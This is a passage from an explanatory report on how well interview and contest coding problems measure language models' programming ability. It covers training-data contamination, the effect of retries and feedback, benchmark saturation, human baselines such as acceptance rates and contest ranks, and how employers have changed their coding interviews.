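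| DeepSeek-V3 | July 2024 | 5.1 | −1.3 to 11.5 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | −11.9 | −18.5 to −5.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | December 2024 | −0.2 | −7.8 to 7.5 |

GPT-4o has the clearest result. When Zhang and Stadie substituted each of five other dates for its real cutoff, the drop disappeared. Claude's result is borderline. DeepSeek-V3's estimate was larger at April and May 2024 than at its real cutoff, so Zhang and Stadie don't count it as a detection.

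GPT-5's negative value is a reason for caution about the method, because contamination that helps a model can't produce it. The controls improved more than GPT-5 on the newer problems, so a change in problems doesn't always affect controls and tested models equally. Part of GPT-4o's drop could likewise come from harder problems affecting it more than they affect the much stronger controls. However, adjusting for difficulty labels barely changed GPT-4o's estimate, which counts against this explanation.

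GPT-4o's 9-point drop at the cutoff probably understates the effect of contamination on older problems. A problem published a month before the cutoff had little time to spread online, while one from 2016 had years. This drop therefore can't be used to estimate how much of GPT-3.5's 62-point fall came from contamination.

### What contamination does to retries

A remembered solution usually passes on the first attempt, which leaves fewer failures to repair. Suppose there are 100 problems and feedback rescues 30% of failures. A model that has seen none of the problems and solves 60 on the first attempt then rescues 12 of the other 40, a gain of 12 points. If it has seen 40 of the problems, as in the earlier example, it solves 74 on the first attempt and rescues 7.8 of the remaining 26. Contamination raises both the first score and the final one but reduces the gain from retries by about a third,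 even though the rescue rate is 30% in both cases.

Feedback may also help a model reproduce solutions it saw in training. For example, a model might write a slow program, receive "time limit exceeded", and then produce a fast solution from its training data. Suppose the model solves only 70% of the 40 seen problems at first, then uses feedback to fix 60% of its failures on these and 30% of its failures on unseen problems. Overall, it fixes 14.4 of 36 failures, or 40%, which overestimates its ability to repair programs for new problems by a third.

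No published study appears to separate these two effects. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELABORATION*, come closest by testing feedback on problems from before and after each model's cutoff. They used 8,320 problems from Codeforces and AtCoder, and the feedback came from another language model, o1-mini, playing a student or an expert programmer. The expert could consult correct solutions. The table shows averages for 12 models:

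| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 32.6% | 23.3% |
| Student feedback | 36.6% | 26.4% |
| Expert feedback | 44.1% | 32.6% |
| Rescue rate with expert feedback | 17% | 12% |

Feedback turned a larger share of failures into correct solutions on the older problems. Recall from training could explain this, but the older problems may also have been easier. The experiment had no arm that resampled without feedback, and its feedback was detailed advice on planning and coding, which is quite different from a judge's error message.

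*A-ProS* (Tabassum, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 367 contest problems using a real judge. GPT-5 solved 39 at first and between 85 and 90 after three repair rounds, with another model diagnosing its failures. The set included 167 problems from the 2011 to 2024 ICPC World Finals, a university championship. Most of those were public before GPT-5's training cutoff, so some of the repairs may have been remembered solutions. The paper doesn't split its main results by date, but the low first score suggests that GPT-5 couldn't simply recall most of the answers.

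There is some evidence that feedback helps even without recall. All 84 LeetCode problems in Hou and Ji's experiment were published after GPT-4's training cutoff, and GPT-4 solved ten more with feedback than with a repeated prompt, although that gap could be chance. A program's text can also offer clues about recall. For the array problem, o4-mini's five-target program is clearly not a copy of the exhaustive solution on walkccc.me, though its training data may have included another solution.

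Testing both feedback and blind resampling on problems from before and after the model's training cutoff could separate the effects. If feedback's advantage over resampling were larger on the older problems, and a model with a later cutoff showed no such difference, recall of training data would be the likely cause.

### The supply of new problems in late 2026

LiveCodeBench's sixth release has 1,055 problems and ends in April 2025, according to *USA* (2026), a September paper on training language agents. In November, *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (2026) still used 131 problems from the last three months of that release, so no later release seems to be in general use.

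Kadam lists training cutoffs as late as June 2026 and notes that several developers state none. A model with a June 2026 cutoff could have seen every problem in LiveCodeBench. The benchmark can still test older models on problems published after their cutoffs, but it has no such problems for the newest models.

LiveCodeBench Pro, another collection of contest problems labeled by date, has public sets that run at least to September 2025. Kadam's 155 contest problems came from it. Testing models with training cutoffs in 2026 requires problems from newer contests.

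Testing only on problems from new contests limits the size of the test. LiveCodeBench gathered about 44 problems a month from its three sites. At that rate, about 176 problems would be available four months after a model's cutoff, enough for a margin of error of ±7 points on a score of 50%. LeetCode alone would provide about 72, for a margin of ±12 points.

If a model solves 97% of unseen problems, contamination can add at most 3 points to its score. But its score on public problems doesn't establish how well it does on unseen ones, because it may have seen the public problems in training. It is therefore unclear how much, if at all, contamination raised GPT-6 Astra's score of 99% on hard LeetCode problems.

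### Fresh, private and rewritten problems

Fresh contest problems have the advantage that anyone can check their dates. But they stay fresh only until the next generation of models, and difficulty varies from set to set. To compare a new model with an old one, the experimenter has to run both on the same new problems.

Replacing a few problems at a time makes this easier. LiveBench, a general benchmark that includes coding, replaces about a sixth of its questions each month, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of top performance. Consecutive versions therefore share most of their questions.

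Private problems can stay in use for longer, so scores from different years are easier to compare. But outsiders can't check them for faulty tests or ambiguous statements. Testing a commercial model also sends the problems to its developer, which could keep them. Roberts and colleagues expect private sets to be useful only for a limited time and costly to maintain. LeetCode's problems don't count as a private set, because only their tests are hidden.

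Rewriting existing problems takes less work than writing new ones, but the changes have to go beyond the wording. A remembered solution to *Add Digits* still works if the statement says "sum" instead of "add". A better rewrite would ask for the number of rounds of addition instead of the final digit, so that the answer for 38 is 2 and the answer for 199 is 3. The formula 1 + (n − 1) mod 9 would no longer help, but a remembered loop still would, since the model only has to add a counter. The experimenter also needs a new reference solution and new tests, and the new version may be harder or easier than the original.

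Experimenters can use rewritten problems to look for memorization even when they don't know a model's training cutoff. They run the model several times on both the original and the rewrite, then compare the pass rates. If the two versions are equally hard, a model that does much better on the original may have memorized it. Experimenters could compare the versions' difficulty using models that have seen neither, but for a problem as old as *Add Digits*, there may be no capable model left that hasn't seen the original.

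## What a score on interview problems says about programming skill

A high score on interview problems shows that a model can write short programs to an exact specification. People often conclude more, for instance that a model which scores as well as good engineers is as good at programming as they are. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The problems are a fair sample of what programmers do.
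2. The model worked under the same conditions as the people in the comparison.
3. Passing reflects a general ability that carries over to other programming work.

Interview problems can help an employer assess job candidates even if they don't resemble the job, as long as people who solve them tend to do the job better. Rieseberg (2026), a hiring manager, writes in *Hunger beats tenure*, a post about interviews at Anthropic, that skill at such problems used to be a "weak but useful predictor" of success on the manager's teams.

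The correlation between interview scores and programming skill among people may not hold for models. Someone who can solve hard algorithm problems has usually spent years writing and debugging software, and has learned other skills by doing so. But a developer can train a model directly on such problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026), for example, describes models trained on 22,000 curated problems.

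### Skills the problems leave out

The problem *Add Digits* specifies exactly what to compute, and nobody has to read or change the program after it passes. In most software work, programmers must find out what users want, fit their changes into other people's code, and leave code that others can maintain. Hume says in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that performance engineers at Anthropic now spend their time on difficult debugging, systems design, performance analysis, checking that systems are correct, and simplifying code written by Claude, the company's model.

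Interview problems also leave out security. A website function that sends users the files they request may pass every test with ordinary file names and still send a password file to anyone who enters the right path. *Add Digits* offers no chance to make a similar mistake, because its program only receives and returns a number and has no access to private data.

The strongest models often write insecure code, which is evidence against the idea that passing tests reflects a general ability. Kadam tested coding agents on SusVibes, a benchmark built from real software repositories, and found that frontier agents wrote working but insecure code on about 40% of tasks. Some of the other attempts presumably didn't work, so the insecure share of the working programs is probably higher.

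Code can also become harder to maintain. Kadam describes SlopCodeBench, in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs. In most runs, the code became wordier and its structure got worse as the agent added to it. Telling the agent to write clean code improved the initial code but did not slow the decline.

The skills are somewhat related, however. Across 13 current models, Kadam found that the more capable ones wrote more maintainable and secure code, but not more efficient code. A high score on interview problems is therefore some evidence of maintainability and security, but testing for them directly is much better evidence.

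According to Kadam, the leading system had reached 97% by September 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real projects. OpenAI had stopped using the benchmark that February because of contamination. Even if contamination inflated that score, it is more relevant to work on large existing projects than any LeetCode score.

### Why the acceptance rate is a poor human baseline

LeetCode publishes an acceptance rate for each problem, which is the share of submissions that were accepted. Arefin used an overall rate of 57.2% as a "human acceptance baseline" and concluded that nine open models were still far below it. The best of them had a mean correctness of 23.64%.

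Those models may well be worse than a typical LeetCode user, but the comparison can't show that, partly because the acceptance rate is the percentage of submissions that pass, not the percentage of people who succeed or problems that get solved. In Hudes's ten-attempt run, 205 of the model's 573 submissions passed, an acceptance rate of 36%, although the model solved 40% of the exercises on the first attempt and 91% within ten.

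People's success rates also depend on whether every attempt counts. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) studied students who described programs in words for a language model to write. The students' success rate was higher when only their last attempt at each problem counted than when every attempt did, because many tried several times before they succeeded or gave up.

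Copied solutions raise a problem's acceptance rate without any improvement in users' programming skill. Suppose 100 users make 300 submissions and 80 pass, a rate of 27%. If another 100 users each paste in a published solution that passes, the rate rises to 180 out of 400, or 45%.

Programs written by language models have the same effect. They also distort LeetCode's speed rankings, which *Performance Review on LLM for solving leetcode problems* (2025) used to compare OpenAI's o1-mini with human programmers. The model's programs were on average faster than 63% of earlier submissions, but this is a comparison with human programmers only if people wrote most of those submissions.

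LeetCode's users also choose which problems to try. A hard problem may attract mainly experienced users and so have a higher acceptance rate than an easy one that beginners attempt. This could be one reason acceptance rates predicted the models' results only loosely. The correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.36, so the rates explained at most 13% of the variation in any model's results. Users choose their programming language too, while Arefin's models had to write in 12. Most of the models' failures were compile errors, which a person working in a familiar language would make less often.

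### How many attempts match a contest or an interview

Contests provide a better baseline, because everyone works on the same new problems for the same length of time. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*, which are typical, contestants rank by points, and ties go to the contestant with the lower penalty. The penalty is the time a contestant took to reach the final score plus five minutes for each incorrect attempt. A contestant who reaches 1,800 points in 100 minutes with no failed attempts beats one who reaches the same score in 90 minutes with three failed attempts, whose penalty is 90 + 15 = 105 minutes.

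AtCoder's rules add a time penalty for each failed attempt, which a fixed cap on attempts can't do. At the 2025 finals of the ICPC, the university programming championship, an experimental OpenAI model needed nine submissions for the hardest problem, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). A cap of one attempt would count that problem as failed, while a cap of ten would count it the same as a problem solved on the first try. AtCoder's rules would count it as solved and add 40 minutes for the eight failures.

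For a fair comparison with human contest ranks, a model should therefore enter the contest with the same time limit, feedback and penalties as the contestants. It should also have similar tools. Willison (2025) reports that OpenAI's system at the ICPC could run code but had no internet access.

A score on archive problems is a poor guide to performance in contests. Billah and Codabux also entered their chatbots in nine virtual contests, which are timed reruns of past contests. The chatbots had scored 58% to 71% on the LeetCode archive, but in the contests they solved only 6 of 16 LeetCode problems and 2 of 33 Codeforces problems. Sixteen problems are too few for a precise rate, and the contest problems may have been harder than the archive problems.

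Even a percentile among contestants, like the one Hou and Ji calculated for GPT-4, depends on who enters and what help they use. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) covers its heuristic contests, where entrants compete for the best score on an open-ended task. AtCoder had found that some chat services now run and improve programs automatically, even when the user types only a standard prompt. It planned to ban generative AI from the short contests and was considering a human-only division for the long ones. If organizers can't enforce such rules, contest rankings will gradually stop being a human baseline.

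A live interview is harder to match. The candidate usually works on one program and can test and revise it before calling it finished. The interviewer may give a hint, for example by asking what the largest-sum program returns for a list of negative numbers. The closest equivalent for a model is one submission with the chance to run code first, plus one repair round for each hint. Nine rounds of feedback from failed hidden tests would give a model far more help than most candidates get.

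The candidate also has to explain the solution, and passing the judge's tests doesn't show that they can. IEEE Spectrum's *Tips for Using AI Tools in Technical Interviews* (2026) describes interviews in which candidates could use any AI assistant. About 20% could not explain their own working solutions. A model can readily produce an explanation, but someone has to check it. In the experiment by Olausson and colleagues, GPT-4's explanations of faulty programs were often wrong.

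| Human result | What it measures | Closest equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Accepted submissions as a share of all submissions | Accepted programs as a share of all programs submitted during retries |
| Contest rank | Points, then time and failed attempts | Entering the contest under its rules, with no separate attempt cap |
| Live interview | One program and its explanation, sometimes with hints | One submission after running code, a repair round per hint, and a reviewed explanation |

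### The AtCoder final of July 2026

In July 2026, an OpenAI system competed against the human finalists in the algorithm division of AtCoder's World Tour Finals, as an exhibition match at an event OpenAI sponsored. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the 12 human finalists were all among the best in the world and that the contest lasted seven hours.

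The five problems were worth 8,300 points in total, and the OpenAI system solved them all. The human runner-up scored 4,300 points, and no human solved problem C or problem E. After two hours, the system had made several attempts at D and E without solving either. It needed about three hours for D and longer for E, although in OpenAI's tests on earlier contests it had typically solved everything in under an hour.

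AtCoder judged solutions and reported failures during the contest, so the system could try again, as the human finalists could. Its failed attempts didn't affect its rank, because penalties only break ties and it finished 4,000 points ahead. The result therefore shows what the system could solve in seven hours, but not how often its first program was right.

The result rules out some explanations for high scores. The problems were new and the system had no internet access, so it could not have remembered or looked up the solutions. It also worked under the same time limit and scoring as the people it beat.

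Five problems are a small sample: a system that solves five randomly chosen problems could have a true success rate as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. But a different system did similarly well soon afterward. Ginsburg reports that a model specialized for contests scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, while the best human scored 498.27. The model had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants.

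Both results measure whole systems rather than single attempts by a model. An OpenAI researcher described the AtCoder system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small amount of added software that lets it use more computing power. Such software can have a model write and discard many programs before submitting one, so a system may write far more programs than it submits.

The extra computation can raise scores a lot. On the 2025 olympiad problems, the smaller of Ginsburg's two models scored 291 points after training. It scored 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3, with a procedure that repeatedly generated, evaluated and refined different solutions.

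The AtCoder result settles whether AI systems can match the best people at new, precisely stated algorithm problems. It is weaker evidence about building software. The competitive programmer Psyho says the problems in AtCoder's onsite algorithm finals require a lot of thought but relatively little effort to implement, according to The Decoder.

### Why archive problems no longer separate the strongest models

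Interview problems are much easier than those in the AtCoder final, and the best models now solve nearly all of them. Rua and colleagues tested 13 models, and 12 of them passed more than 90% of their LeetCode attempts, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models score close to the highest level reached and their scores are too similar to tell apart. They measure this with an index between 0 and 1:

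S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the first- and fifth-placed models, and SE is the standard error of their difference. The researchers calculate SE as if a benchmark with n problems had only √n problems, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating.

Suppose the first model scores 99% on 99 problems and the fifth scores 97%. SE is then 6.3 points, R is 0.32 and the index is 0.90, which counts as very high saturation. Using all 99 problems in the calculation, rather than the square root of 99, lowers SE to 2.0 points and the index to 0.36, so the label depends heavily on that choice. By either calculation, the two-point gap could easily be chance. If the two models' results are independent, reducing the margin of error to two points would take about 375 problems. The gap is also only two problems, so two faulty tests could produce it.

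By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined were highly or very highly saturated. Benchmarks with more problems tended to be less saturated. Keeping the test data private made no detectable difference, but only four benchmarks were private, so a real benefit could have gone undetected.

Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can simply mean that models have mastered the task, and that probably explains much of it here. OpenAI's system solved new problems that no human finalist solved, so it would be surprising if the company's later models could solve interview problems only by remembering them.

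Researchers can still compare strong models on archive problems by measuring something other than correctness, such as running time. Rua and colleagues found that the other models' correct LeetCode solutions took 1.1 to 1.6 times as long to run as GPT-6 Astra's. They had chosen problems on which efficient and inefficient programs differ most, so the gaps would probably be smaller on a random selection.

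### How employers changed their interviews

Digital Today, citing a Business Insider report of May 7, 2026, describes a Google interview pilot in which candidates read an existing codebase, find errors and improve its performance with help from Gemini. Entrepreneur's *Google Is Testing a New Rule That Could Transform Job Interviews* adds that the pilot covers early and mid-career roles on selected US teams. Google's head of recruiting said the company wanted interviews to reflect how its teams now work.

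The trading firm Jane Street made a smaller change. In November 2026, it announced in *Our software engineering interviews are changing (a little)* that some on-site interviews for campus candidates now included trial rounds on software design, checking code, and using language models to write it. Most rounds are still traditional coding interviews without AI assistance.

Rieseberg went furthest and stopped giving coding interviews in October 2026. In the post, Rieseberg argues that a small coding challenge now reveals as little as a quiz on assembly, the low-level language that few programmers still write by hand, because Claude is better at both. Rieseberg has also seen the most effective engineers succeed regardless of how they do on such tests. This is one manager's experience, and the post includes no data on hires. TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing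 Claude is better at them* (2026) reports that the change applies only to Rieseberg's team, and that Anthropic still asks applicants not to use Claude in interviews unless told otherwise.

One way AI can make a coding test less useful to employers is that candidates may hand the work to a model, so the result reveals little about them. Supervision can prevent this. TechSpot cites an October survey of 1,500 employers by the job site ZipRecruiter, in which 62.5% of information-sector employers made applicants take a formal skills test at the first stage. Around 70% had moved such tests to supervised or in-person sessions.

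The other possibility, which Rieseberg argues for, is that the job no longer depends on the skill because engineers leave that part of the work to a model. The test then predicts job performance less well even if every candidate is honest, so supervision doesn't help. Jane Street has kept most of its old interviews, so it evidently believes they still reveal something.

Hume shows how hard it is to find a replacement. Since early 2024, more than 1,000 candidates had taken a take-home test in which they sped up code for a simulated chip, and Hume says the test identified several of the team's best engineers. Then Claude Opus 4 outperformed most applicants. Hume made the test harder, and Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human result within the two-hour limit. Opus 4.5 failed a third version, which uses puzzles with a tiny, unusual instruction set, but that version looks much less like the job.

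These changes are evidence about how well the tests work for hiring people. They don't show whether models can manage large projects. An employer might drop the coding interview because models can do most of the job, or because they can do only the part that the interview tests.

### The case for the score

Hume says the work now left to performance engineers is hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context. Interview problems don't have this drawback. LeetCode's judge graded about 9,000 programs for Rua and colleagues without anyone having to read them. The same number of code reviews or month-long projects would be far too expensive for most researchers.

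The verdict also doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Measures of code quality can disagree, as Kadam found when models revised their programs to satisfy an automatic code checker. The checker found fewer problems, but a language model acting as judge rated the revised code lower for every model tested. "Accepted" always means that the program passed the tests, though the tests themselves can be wrong.

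Interview problems suit controlled experiments because other researchers can repeat the measurement on the same problems. Testing whether feedback beats blind resampling requires thousands of graded programs and a clear definition of success, but the problems don't have to resemble a programmer's job.

A low score is also informative, because a model that can't write a short program to an exact specification is unlikely to do better when the specification is vague and the program is long.
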